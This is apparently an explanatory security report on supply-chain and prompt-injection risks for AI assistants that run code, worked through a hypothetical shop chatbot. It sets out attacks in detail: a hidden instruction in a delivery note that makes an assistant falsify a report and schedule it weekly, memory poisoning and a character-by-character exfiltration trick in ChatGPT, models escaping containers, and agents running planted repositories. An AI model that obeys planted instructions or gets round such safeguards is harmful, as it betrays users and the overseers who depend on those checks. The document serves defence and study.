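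Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names were invented, and 2.2–3.4% of the answers contained at least one invented name. The best of the five did no better than the best model of 2024 (3.6%), but DeepSeek's open-weight model had caught up with the commercial ones. At these rates, an assistant that wrote a thousand programs a day would name a non-existent package in roughly 20 to 35 of them. The shop's figure would probably be lower, because spreadsheet sums rarely need unusual packages. Churilov did not test agents that can look packages up, or any model released after March 2026.

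The measured rate of invented package names depends a good deal on how researchers count. Earlier versions of Churilov's study used old registry lists and mistook some module names in correct code for package names, which inflated every model's rate. Model size affects the rate even more. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers eight models, some very small, and reports that 24.7% of their Python package names were invented. Giving the models retrieved information about packages reduced this to 11.5%. A company that runs a small model on its own hardware to save money should expect a rate closer to these than to Churilov's.

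Churilov could check how often attackers exploit the invented names because a list of them had accidentally been public for six months. Of 2,282 names, 25 (about 1%) had been registered by November 2026. Churilov found no difference in registration between the names on the public list and the rest, although the sample was only big enough to detect a large effect. At least one of the 25 carried malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect the contents of another 22, and some may belong to researchers or defenders who wanted to keep attackers from using the names. All five models invented 104 of the names, so an attacker who registered just one of these could reach customers of several AI companies.

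*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (Eriksen, 2026) describes how Eriksen registered the package name `react-codeshift` in January 2026, before an attacker did. No such package had ever existed, but 237 GitHub repositories contained instructions for agents to install it. Aikido, the security company that published the research, traced the name to a single upload of 47 AI-written skills, in which a model had apparently blended the names of two real packages. People had copied the skills, and even translated them into Japanese, without trying the command. Eriksen's empty package got a couple of downloads a day, which Aikido attributes to agents following the instructions. The `npx` command downloads a package and runs it in one step, so an attacker who had registered the name could have had malicious code run without doing anything more.

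*Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026) describes an attack in which someone publishes an innocent-looking skill whose text makes a coding agent more likely to invent packages and write commands that install them. A reviewer who searches the skill for malicious code would find none.

### Invented extensions and repositories

Models have less information about extensions than about packages, because extensions are newer. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, sent 15,000 requests for a suitable skill to 12 combinations of model and agent software. On average, about 36% of the different names returned matched no skill in any registry or on GitHub, with a range of 6.5% to 62.0%. These percentages count each name once, however often it appeared, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the package studies.

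Eleven of the 12 combinations had web search and were instructed to use it. Searching helped little because many of the invented names were also the names of real products or ordinary capabilities. A search for such a name returns plenty of results, but they don't show that anyone has published a skill under it. Restricting the answers to retrieved registry entries cut the rate from 40.8% to 3.2%, but even the best-defended system then recommended the right skill only about one time in six. Yuan and colleagues therefore want registries to reserve commonly invented names and verify recommendations. At the time of the study, one large registry, ClawHub, accepted publishers whose accounts were a week old.

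Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, tested whether such names could lead to code execution. People often ask a coding assistant to copy a repository by the project's name alone, so the assistant has to supply the owner. The models they tested got the owner wrong for 92% of recently popular repositories. The researchers registered some of the wrong addresses, planted instructions there and made ordinary requests to commercial products. Coding assistants fetched the planted repository and carried out its instructions in 20–65% of attempts. For three general-purpose assistants asked to install a skill, the figure was 40–100%.

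Each of these results comes from only 10 or 20 attempts, on names the team had chosen because models got them wrong. The results indicate what happens once an attacker holds the right name, but not how often users encounter one. Still, they show that a capable model can't be relied on to notice something odd after the download. Claude Opus 4.6, running in the assistant OpenClaw, fetched the planted skill in eight of ten attempts, and the planted code ran each time.

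### The trading agent: a bad choice or a manipulated one

On 28 February 2026, a change that lists Claude Opus as co-author added a new dependency to a developer's project for an automated cryptocurrency trader. Pezo (2026) published the original investigation, *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, for the security company ReversingLabs on 29 April. The new package, `@solana-launchpad/sdk`, offered real functions for launching crypto tokens and contained no malicious code itself, but it depended on a malicious package that posed as a data-validation tool. That second package collected files likely to hold passwords and wallet keys and sent them to the attackers.

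The two layers let the attackers replace the payload without losing the bait's good reputation. When npm removed an earlier payload package in October 2025, the attackers published the same code under another name that day and pointed the bait at it. Pezo attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea.

Pezo suspects that the attackers were targeting AI coding agents, because the packages came with long, boastful documentation of a kind that might persuade a model. He also found a post on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, in which a bot said it had used the same bait package for a function it needed. If Pezo is right, the attackers influenced the choice much as an advertiser does. But he presents no injected instruction and no record of the coding session, and the co-author label doesn't show whether Claude or the human developer first proposed the package. The evidence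 supports a bad choice, possibly encouraged by bait, but doesn't establish that anyone manipulated Claude. A person who read only the chosen package could have made the same mistake.

The OECD's *AI-Assisted Commit Enables North Korean Malware Attack on Crypto Trading Agent*, a summary marked as AI-generated, states that the malware "enabled theft of crypto assets" and treats the harm to users as having happened. Pezo writes that the package gave attackers access to wallets and funds, but he documents no theft.

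The case shows the limits of several popular defences. Blocking install scripts would not have stopped the theft code, which ran when a program used the package. The bait had been on npm for about five months, longer than any practical waiting period. Checking a public malware list would not have flagged the bait either, because its entry in OSV, a widely used vulnerability database, dates from 10 June, six weeks after Pezo's report (*MAL-2026-5495*, 2026). ReversingLabs had been detecting malicious versions of the payload package since October, so checking the whole dependency tree against the company's data could have caught it.

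### Cline: a chain of misplaced trust

The trading-agent developer took in a bad package, while at Cline, an AI coding tool with millions of installations, an intruder published one in the company's name. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) agrees on most of the sequence with *Clinejection* (2026), by Adnan Khan, the researcher who found the underlying flaw.

1. In December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up a Claude-based bot to sort the problem reports that users file on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by filing a report, and the bot had a shell. The maintainers had in effect trusted every stranger's text with commands.
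2. They relied on the bot's narrow GitHub permissions, which didn't let it change Cline's code. But the bot shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that built Cline's nightly releases. Code running in the bot's environment could plant files there.
3. The nightly job trusted the cached files while it held the access tokens for publishing. Those tokens worked for ordinary releases too.
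4. Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried repeatedly to reach someone. Cline acted only when he published his findings on 9 February, and then removed the bot within 30 minutes.
5. While replacing its tokens, Cline deleted the wrong one for npm. Staff trusted a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not display the exposed one. The next day, an anonymous correspondent told Khan that the stolen credentials still worked. He passed the warning on, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all.
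6. On 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Its only meaningful change was an install script that added OpenClaw to the user's machine. Users' package managers accepted the release because the token was valid.

Cline replaced the release after about eight hours. It describes OpenClaw as legitimate software and reports that no attacker took user data. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats an estimate of about 4,000 downloads, which does not necessarily mean 4,000 machines. The damage was small because the intruder chose a harmless payload. Any other code in the install script would have run with the permissions of whoever installed the tool.

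It has not been proven that the attacker got in through the bot. Khan demonstrated the first step in his own copy of the repository, where the bot installed a package whose install script ran his code, and the model had no chance to inspect the script. He also found signs in Cline's build logs that somebody had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February. But he calls the bot only the most obvious way in, and the AI Incident Database's *Unknown Actor Reportedly Exploited Cline's Claude-Powered GitHub Issue-Triage Workflow* (2026) also doesn't present the connection as established, though LWN's headline does.

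Cline concluded that its set-up had been "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". It has since removed the bot, stopped using caches in jobs that hold publishing credentials, and replaced its permanent npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a particular version of the source code. Staff now also check that revoked tokens no longer work.

### Five controls and their costs

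The most effective control for a customer-facing assistant is to forbid installation at run time. The shop's engineers build the Python environment in advance with the packages that spreadsheets usually need, and the assistant uses only those. If the model invents a package name, the result is only an error message. However, some requests will fail, and someone has to rebuild the environment when customers' needs change. The environment must also be isolated from the network, because code that can reach a package registry can try to download a package itself.

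The engineers still install packages when they build the environment. The company can limit what they install by running an internal mirror, which is its own registry containing only copies of approved packages. The mirror doesn't help if a package manager can download packages from elsewhere, so npm 12's block on Git repositories and web addresses matters here too. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* describes how pnpm applies a similar rule to the dependencies of dependencies. Running a mirror takes staff time, and developers will complain about waiting for approvals. Automatically copying every requested package to the mirror avoids that work but leaves the packages unchecked.

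Pinning means recording the exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies, together with a checksum, a short value computed from the file's contents that changes if the contents do. A developer who had pinned Cline 2.2.3 would not have received 2.3.0. The package manager also has to stop when a checksum doesn't match. Before version 11.4, pnpm instead logged the mismatch during an ordinary install, fetched the package details again and overwrote the recorded checksum, according to Kochan in *pnpm 11.4*. Python's package manager, pip, has a mode that rejects any file without a matching checksum, and another that accepts only prebuilt packages, so no build script runs. Pinned versions don't receive security fixes until someone updates them. A checksum shows only that the file is the one the engineers approved, so if they had pinned the trading agent's bait package, the checksum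 would have matched and the package would still have been installed.

A waiting period keeps new releases out until other people have had time to find the malicious ones. pnpm has refused versions less than 24 hours old by default since April 2026. npm has offered the same setting since February, but Robert notes that it is off by default. The software company CoreMedia adopted a one-day wait because, according to its *Release Notes / Version 13.2512.0*, registries remove most malicious releases within an hour. A one-day wait would have avoided the unauthorised Cline release. But waiting also delays urgent security fixes, and npm now warns users when this happens. CoreMedia exempts its own packages. Exempting a trusted publisher is convenient, but it would let through a malicious release from someone who had stolen that publisher's token.

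A person needs to review extensions, because the danger may lie in ordinary prose. Automated scans help the reviewer decide where to look. In ClawHub's *Solpaw* (2026), for instance, the registry's scanner warned that a skill for launching crypto tokens could spend from the user's wallet and that its code seemed to contradict its documentation. These warnings don't prove that the skill is malicious, and the scanner reads files without running them. A reviewer should confirm the publisher through the vendor's own site, read the instructions and scripts in full, and check which credentials a tool server would hold and who can connect to it. Each update needs another review, so this control takes the most work of the five. For a shop, it is usually sensible to connect very few extensions and not let the model choose any.

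Checking that a package exists is a weak substitute for these measures. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own machine, and its classifier flagged 179 of 823 package suggestions as suspect. Half of the suspect names existed on PyPI. Some of those packages are probably harmless, but an invented name also passes an existence check once an attacker has registered it.

### One package request at the kitchenware shop

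The model has written a program to read the café owner's file, but the program imports a package with a plausible name and the import fails. The model then makes a tool call to install the package. The orchestrator has no install function, so it returns an error and a list of the available packages. The model tries again with one of those. If that fails too, it asks the owner to save the file in a current format and upload it again. Most customers can do that in a minute, and the shop avoids installing code from an unknown author to read one spreadsheet.

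The orchestrator also records the request. Suppose a dozen customers hit the same problem in a month and an engineer decides to look into it. She ignores the package name the model produced and looks for a library that the file format's maintainers or a well-known project recommend. If the model invented the name and no such package exists, she has nothing further to check. If a package by that name exists but appeared three weeks ago and no established project mentions it, she does not use it.

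Say she finds a real library with four dependencies. She checks all five packages against more than one source of malware reports, since the trading agent's bait looked clean on its own. She picks a release that is at least a few days old, copies the packages to the shop's mirror and records their versions and checksums. Then she builds a new environment with install scripts disabled and tries the library on sample files in an isolated copy without any of the shop's credentials. The job might take half a day, and the new environment goes live the following week. If the library needs an install script, she has to read the script before allowing it, or find another library.

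## Checking what a chatbot can build and leave behind in its own environment

Refusing new packages doesn't stop the shop's assistant from writing its own programs, which is how it answers questions about spreadsheets. Suppose that, for convenience, the shop has also given each customer a folder that survives between visits, and has let the assistant keep notes about customers in its memory and repeat a report every week. The café owner uploads this month's deliveries and asks which boxes never arrived. A driver who has been stealing boxes has hidden an instruction in one of the delivery notes.

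1. The assistant reads the spreadsheet, including the hidden instruction.
2. It writes a Python file, supposedly to tidy up the dates.
3. It runs the file in the sandbox and gets a plausible list, which leaves out the boxes this driver took.
4. It saves the file in the owner's folder and stores a memory that this customer's delivery reports need it.
5. It schedules the report for every Monday.

The driver's code will now run each week on the owner's latest deliveries, and deleting the original spreadsheet won't stop it. But the shop permits all five steps, and an honest customer might ask for all of them.

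### Why approving each step misses the effect

Checking each tool call before running it would not reveal the danger at step 5. The orchestrator would see a customer's report going into that customer's schedule, which is what the scheduling tool is for. The danger comes from the file's origin, which the call doesn't show. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, notes the same difficulty with attacks that move from one tool to another. *AgentLAB* (2026) builds a test around this difficulty. One model splits a task that an agent would refuse into a series of innocuous tool calls, and another writes a prompt for each call and rewords it whenever the attack stalls.

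According to *AgentTrust* (2026), most guardrails in production judge one call at a time. Many products don't check even single calls thoroughly. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit of three agent frameworks. All three controlled which tools a model could use, but none checked the values inside a call by default.

Asking a person to approve each step gives limited protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of individual permission requests. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw a clearly dangerous command in place of one request, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to justify making that check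 the default, and the testers may have been careless because none of their own code was at risk. However, the planted command was obviously dangerous, and a harmless-looking step in a longer attack would be harder to catch. Users rejected 39% of whole plans, though some of them probably just disliked the approach.

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) divide an attack into seven stages, from the first injection to the final theft or damage. One stage is persistence, in which the attack survives the conversation it began in. Among 36 studies and incidents, they count at least 21 attacks that pass through four or more stages in their abstract, but fifteen in their introduction. They chose prominent cases, so neither figure indicates how often ordinary attacks get that far.

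### What can outlast a conversation

An attack can persist in any of the six places below. One of them, the custom assistant, is a chatbot that someone has set up with its own instructions, files and tools for other people to use. The custom GPT in the next section's ChatGPT research is an example.

| What remains | Who can write to it | What later reads it | How to reset it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | The user; the model, under the influence of any text it has read | The model, in later conversations | Delete every entry that nobody can account for, and keep memory off until then. |
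| Saved files | The user; any code that runs in the workspace | Later sessions, and agents that look for instruction files by name | Delete the workspace and restore the user's own files from a clean copy. |
| Configuration | The user; installed software; contributors to a shared project | The assistant, at start-up or before each message | Restore a reviewed copy, and check settings outside the project too. |
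| Scheduled tasks | The user; the model, if it has a scheduling tool | The scheduler, usually with nobody watching | Delete all tasks, revoke their access tokens and recreate the ones people need. |
| Custom assistants | The creator and anyone with editing rights | Everyone who opens the assistant | Rebuild it from reviewed instructions, files and tool connections. |
| Automated workflows | Anyone with an editing account, or anyone at all if the server requires no login | The server, whenever something triggers the workflow | Upgrade the server, then replace its keys and passwords, then restore workflows from an old backup. |

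A saved file is most dangerous when a program treats it as instructions. Some coding agents treat any file called AGENTS.md this way, and in October Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* that a planted file of that name could get agents to run malware. Settings files can have the same effect. Check Point Research found that Claude Code took some of its settings from a project file, so anyone who could contribute to the project could add a hook, a command that runs automatically at a set point while the tool works. An assistant that can edit its own settings may also be able to weaken the approvals meant to restrain it.

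Resetting one file or setting is often not enough to undo a compromise. In a demonstration by researchers at Cisco, Claude Code offered to install a project's packages and the user agreed. An install script then overwrote the memory files of all the user's projects and added a hook that inserted text before every message. It also changed the user's shell start-up file so that launching Claude Code would turn automatic memory back on. Clearing the memory files would have left the hook in place, and turning memory off would have lasted only until the next launch.

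Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of each memory file directly into its system prompt, and the poisoned assistant recommended keeping secret keys in shared source code. In version 2.1.50, Anthropic stopped putting user memories in the system prompt, which gives them less authority. Anthropic also told Cisco that it fully trusts the machine's user and any script running as that user, and that users are responsible for vetting what they install. That boundary is defensible for a programmer's own laptop, but it would not suit the kitchenware shop, whose assistant runs code for strangers.

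### Poisoned memory, constructed and documented

Memory poisoning means planting false facts or instructions in what an assistant remembers. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, lists it separately in its top ten for AI agents. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* explains this entry through the Cisco case.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian constructed a forged-request scenario but did not test it. A user who is logged in to an assistant opens an attacker's web page in the same browser, and the page makes the browser send a request to the part of the assistant's service that saves memories. Browsers attach login cookies automatically, so unless the service checks where the request came from, it stores the attacker's sentence as the user's own memory. In the example, the sentence gives the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet as an institution's verified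 payment address. It does no harm until the user asks where to send a payment and the model answers from memory.

A filter for injected instructions could miss the stored sentence because no model read a malicious prompt when the memory was written, and because the sentence is a false fact rather than an instruction. An old defense for the web half of the problem is to require an unpredictable token in each genuine request and check which site sent it. For the memory half, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend asking the user to confirm important entries, recording where each entry came from, and never letting a memory override a decision about a transaction.

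Researchers have manipulated ChatGPT's real memory as well. The security blog Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* explored doing this through connected apps, uploaded documents and web browsing. By the time the security company Radware examined the feature in September 2025, OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using its memory in any chat that had already used a connector (a link to an outside service such as Gmail). Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the researchers reversed the order, because ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use a connector.

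In the demonstration, a file that the user shared planted two rules in ChatGPT's memory. The first required ChatGPT to fetch an email from the attacker and follow its instructions before answering any message. The second required it to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. Both rules carried over into new chats. To get the data out, the attacker had to bypass a second safeguard, which stopped ChatGPT from adding information to a web address. The attacker supplied a list of complete addresses, one for each character, and ChatGPT spelled out the data by visiting them in order, which the safeguard allowed because the addresses were unchanged.

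Radware reported the flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. Radware does not describe the fix. It may have left old memories in place, so anyone who suspects they shared such a file should still read through their stored memories.

In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), researchers used outside content to plant invented memories in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and found that warnings in the prompt protected models inconsistently. Classifiers that examined a model's internal activations did much better, scoring 0.93–0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adapting a classifier to a different model reduced the score to 0.74–0.85. A shop that rents a model usually can't see its activations, so it has to control what the assistant stores. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that saving and recalling memories more freely makes agents better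 at long tasks but also gives attackers more openings. A shop assistant has few long tasks, so it doesn't need to remember much.

### Workflow builders: Langflow

In a visual workflow builder, people connect boxes (a model, a database, a piece of Python) into a flow, which a server saves and runs when something triggers it. The product exists to run user-defined flows, so engineers can't remove that sink. They can still decide who may define a flow and what the server can reach.

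Langflow, an open-source builder, has had repeated trouble with the first of these. According to SecurityWeek, CVE-2025-3248 let attackers without an account run code through the part of Langflow's web interface that checked users' code. Version 1.3.0 fixed the flaw. MITRE's public record, *Langflow < 1.3.0 Unauthenticated RCE via /api/v1/validate/code*, shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 5 May 2025 and rates attacks on it as automatable.

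Attackers have kept coming back to servers they can reach without a login:

- CVE-2026-33017 involved the building of public flows. GCVE's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) dates its entry in CISA's catalogue to 25 March 2026.
- CVE-2026-0768 let outsiders run Python code, and Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, reported attacks on 1 September.
- CVE-2026-33497 let outsiders read files through the feature that serves profile pictures. One of those files held the key that signs Langflow's login tokens. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) counted 275 internet addresses trying it in the last two weeks of August.

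An attacker who has copied the signing key can keep forging logins after the upgrade, so the operator must also replace the key. The reset in the table above puts this step after the upgrade because replacing the key earlier would let the attacker read the new one.

The attacks above need no model or chat message, but two other Langflow flaws involve its built-in chat assistant, which writes new components on request. In CVE-2026-9196, Langflow validated the model's Python by running it on the server before the user had approved it, according to IBM's *Security Bulletin*. Version 1.11.0 fixed that in August 2026, but a similar flaw, CVE-2026-110193, had been found by the end of October. It let a user with a low-privileged account get the assistant to produce or submit a component that ran operating-system commands, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated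 Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026). Version 1.13.0 fixes it.

The two routes need different defences. A login page and a firewall would have kept outsiders away from the exposed interface, but both chat flaws required an account, so a dishonest colleague who had one could still have exploited them. To prevent that, the server has to run model-written code in a sandbox, even while checking it. The server could also allow only approved components, but Langflow's first attempt at this, an optional hardening mode, compared only part of each component's checksum. IBM warns that an attacker could craft malicious code to match that part (CVE-2026-9201).

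Langflow's default settings added to the exposure. Up to version 1.12.8, automatic login was on by default and made every visitor an administrator, although a comment in the code marked the setting as for development only. Version 1.13 turned it off. The Hacker News found six Langflow flaws in CISA's catalogue at the end of October 2026, so a company that runs any such builder should keep it off the public internet and upgrade quickly.

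### Breaking the five-step flow

The shop can interrupt the driver's plan at several points.

*Separating planning from execution.* *ToolFence* (2026) has one model call plan the task from only the user's request and the tool descriptions, before any untrusted content arrives. The plan limits how often each tool may run and where each sensitive value may come from. A payment's recipient, for example, might have to come from the user's request or from a named field in a named record. Ordinary code checks every proposed call against the plan. The café owner asked which boxes never arrived, so the plan contains no saving or scheduling, and step 4 fails. But the model still writes its calculation after reading the delivery notes, so this month's list may be wrong. Brodt and colleagues describe a way around such designs, in which injected text stays in the conversation and takes effect in the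 next round, after the user says something ordinary such as "thanks". The planner must therefore never receive text left over from earlier tool results.

*Read-only configuration.* The standing instructions, tool list, approval rules and start-up files belong where neither the assistant nor code in the sandbox can change them. A memory that names a program to run is also configuration. If the shop limits memory to a few fields, such as language and date format, the assistant can't store the driver's note at step 4.

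A fixed workflow sets the order of steps in ordinary code. *Concordat* (2026) describes an airline's assistant that must get an explicit yes before changing a booking. When an impatient customer says to stop asking and just do it, the model treats that as consent. A standard benchmark scored most such conversations as successes because the bookings came out right. Concordat enforces the order by withholding a tool until the conversation reaches the stage where it is allowed. The shop could offer scheduling only after the customer presses a button outside the chat, and let the scheduler repeat only reports that the shop's programmers wrote. Step 5 would then fail, but customers who need unusual reports would have to ask for them each week. Using prepared reports for every delivery question would break the flow as early as step 2, but customers would lose the flexibility that the Python service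 is meant to provide.

*Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that an agent can keep a permission long after the user's consent has lapsed, and that usually no mechanism detects this. A schedule that ends after four weeks unless the customer renews it would limit the driver to four false reports. But people may come to approve renewals without reading them, so deleting model-written files at the end of each session is safer.

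*Review of whole sequences.* *AgentTrust* compares an agent's actions, in order, with seven known dangerous chains, including one that installs something persistent, and can raise an alarm before a chain is complete. It misses chains that aren't on its list. Other systems track values from call to call, but *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that they can enforce only what their monitor observes. The shop's orchestrator observes a single call to run Python, even if the program creates many files. It should therefore mark every file leaving the sandbox as derived from the uploaded spreadsheet, and block the scheduling of any marked file until an employee has reviewed the whole flow.

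| Control | Where it breaks the flow | What the driver still gets |
|---|---|---|
| Planning before reading | Step 4: the plan includes no saving | One false list |
| Read-only configuration | Step 4: memory can't name a program | One false list and an unused file |
| Fixed workflow | Step 5: the scheduler accepts only the shop's reports | One false list, and a file the assistant might reuse |
| Review of whole sequences | Step 5: the file's origin blocks the schedule | The same, unless the monitor misses a step |
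| Expiry | After step 5: the schedule lapses | Up to four weekly reports |

None of the five controls, as set up here, affects steps 1 to 3. While the driver's code runs, only the sandbox limits what it can reach.

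## Isolating the environment in which a chatbot runs code

A program uses system calls to request files, memory and network connections from the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles those calls, and therefore in what an attacker has to break to reach the host, the machine running the sandbox.

### Four kinds of sandbox

*A restricted interpreter* runs code in an ordinary process on the host but refuses certain operations, such as opening files. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) lists engines for WebAssembly, a compact program format that browsers can run, as a memory-safe environment for this purpose. An attacker can escape if a permitted feature gives access to a forbidden one or if the interpreter has an exploitable flaw.

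The kernel can also enforce the restrictions, so that they apply to programs in any language. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that does this on Linux. The tool adds about 5 milliseconds to a program's startup time, and Python and its compiled libraries ran unmodified once the researchers granted access to a few temporary folders. But the restricted program still uses the host's kernel, and Wang and Zheng do not claim to defend against attacks that exploit kernel flaws. For services that run code from hostile strangers side by side, they recommend a small virtual machine instead.

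An ordinary container gives code its own view of files, processes and the network, but shares the host's kernel. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this is the most common way to run code that models write. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) describes two realistic ways to escape a container, through careless configuration or a known but unpatched flaw. In its tests, leading models carried out such escapes themselves, so an attacker may no longer need much expertise. The paper also cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends using a virtual machine at minimum, with a container inside it to further restrict privileges.

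A carelessly configured container can let an attacker escape without attacking the kernel. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) describes AIRecon, a security-testing agent whose container shared the host's network. The orchestrator ran on the host and accepted chat messages without a login. Code in the container could therefore message the model and ask it to run more code, which the Python tool ran on the host. The paper found that developers often give containers more permissions than they need, or run them fully privileged for convenience.

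*A container with an intercepting kernel layer* sends its system calls to a substitute kernel, an ordinary program that handles most of them itself. The best-known example is Google's gVisor. To escape, an attacker has to find a flaw in the substitute and then exploit the real kernel through the few requests the substitute passes to it. The container loses some speed and compatibility because the substitute has to imitate Linux exactly. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on a healthcare deployment, puts the overhead at 2 to 5 milliseconds per new network connection and about 20–40% for sequential file reads.

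Engineers at the Chinese technology company Tencent ran 74,379 software tests with and without gVisor to measure its compatibility (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026, *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*). The pass rate was 86.78% without gVisor and 85.18% with it, rising to 86.91% after the engineers repaired the differences they found. The final gap is too small to be meaningful, and most of the 13% that still failed had faulty tests or missing files. Before the repairs, one discrepancy made an idle terminal program use 96.6% of a processor core. The tests were programming tasks, which probably use more of Linux than a café's spreadsheet does.

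*A small virtual machine*, or microVM, has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. An attacker who takes over that kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To get out, they also have to break the virtual machine monitor, the program that simulates the hardware. *SideKernel* (2026) lists Amazon's Lambda service and the agent platforms E2B and Vercel Sandbox among those that rely on this boundary. Programs run on a real Linux kernel, so few need changes. Tan and colleagues chose gVisor partly for cost, because it runs inside rented virtual machines, whereas they say microVMs need whole physical servers.

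The start-up times below are Wang and Zheng's approximate figures, and the first is for their own tool.

| Sandbox | Shared with the host | What an escape requires | Start-up | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted interpreter or process | The kernel, and sometimes the process | A gap in the rules, or a flaw in the interpreter or kernel | 6 ms | Rules need tuning; WebAssembly supports fewer libraries |
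| Ordinary container | The kernel | A careless configuration or a kernel flaw | 300 ms | Someone has to maintain the images |
| Container with gVisor | The kernel, behind a substitute | A flaw in the substitute, then a way through the real kernel | 200 ms | Slower file access; occasional incompatibilities |
| MicroVM | The physical hardware | A flaw in the virtual machine monitor | 100 ms | Needs hardware support for virtual machines |

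These differences matter to a programmer whose agent runs dozens of short commands a minute, but for data analysis, loading the libraries takes longer than starting the sandbox. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured three common Python libraries, which each took between 1.0 and 2.8 seconds to load from a well-prepared disk image. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a sandbox's memory with the library already loaded, made a gVisor sandbox ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. A company with a slow sandbox should therefore look at the libraries before it considers weaker isolation. It has to make the snapshot before any customer's data enters the sandbox, or that data will be copied into every later customer's sandbox.

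Snapshots also suit a shop that forbids installing packages at run time. Sivaraman and colleagues studied 6,833 agent sessions and found that in 30.8% of them the agent imported more packages after its first step, so a snapshot must include more packages than a customer's first request appears to need.

For a service open to strangers, the kitchenware shop should use microVMs, probably rented from a provider, or gVisor if microVMs are too expensive. Either way, each session needs a new sandbox.

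### What the code can reach without escaping

None of these boundaries helps if the sandbox already holds something worth stealing, so the shop has to decide separately what to put in the sandbox and what to connect to it.

The sandbox should receive only copies of the files needed for the task. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) presents an open-source microVM system for coding agents that follows this rule strictly. It copies the project into the sandbox without its password and key files, and makes the operating system's disk read-only. It returns the agent's changes as a list of edits, which software outside the sandbox approves file by file. The shop's version can be simpler, taking in one spreadsheet and returning one result.

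*Secrets.* Code can leak any secret it can read, as the Codex flaw showed with a GitHub token. Ghosh's system gives the agent a placeholder instead of each key. When the agent sends a request to the service the key belongs to, a program on the host replaces the placeholder with the real key. Malicious code can still misuse that service during the session, but it can't steal the key. The shop's spreadsheet programs don't call any service, so they need no placeholders.

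A cloud machine can get information about itself from a metadata service at a special internal address. This information often includes temporary credentials for the machine's role, which is the set of permissions its owner has assigned to it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the Code Interpreter in Amazon's AgentCore, a service that runs code for companies' AI agents in microVMs. It found that code inside could get the role's credentials with a plain web request. Amazon has since made newly deployed agents get a session token first. This blocks an outsider who can only make a server fetch an address, but code already running inside can request the token too.

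Unit 42 doesn't consider access to these credentials a vulnerability in itself when the service is built to run code. The harm depends on what the role permits. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) reports that the default role in Amazon's starter kit could read every storage bucket in the customer's account and had full access to its databases and stored secrets. A shop that accepted this default would have given the driver's script the same access, even if the microVM worked as intended. The shop should give the sandbox a role with no permissions and also block the metadata address.

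A sandbox that serves two customers in succession can leak the first customer's files to the second. Some systems save time by letting requests share live memory, and Sivaraman and colleagues warn that this can weaken isolation. A company that rents sandboxes should also ask the provider whether its customers' code shares a kernel with other companies' code.

Code that can't send anything out can only harm its own session. Many operators therefore block outbound traffic (egress) except to a list of approved destinations. Such a list is hard to get right. Wang and Zheng point out that one network address can serve both an approved site and an attacker's, so a filter has to examine more than the address. Ghosh notes that an approved site that fetches other pages on request can pass data on. Operators can also overlook traffic that doesn't look like a connection.

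### The ChatGPT runtime flaw

ChatGPT analyses uploaded files by writing Python and running it in a Linux container. OpenAI had designed the container so that it could not make direct requests to the internet, and researchers' attempts to contact outside machines from it failed. ChatGPT's legitimate route for sending data to outside companies is through custom GPTs, where a dialogue box names the destination and the user must agree before the data is sent.

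Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (30 March 2026) describes a way around both safeguards. The container could still use the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates domain names into numerical network addresses. To look up a name, a computer sends a query to a server called a resolver. If the resolver doesn't have the answer stored, it queries the server responsible for that domain, which the domain's owner can run.

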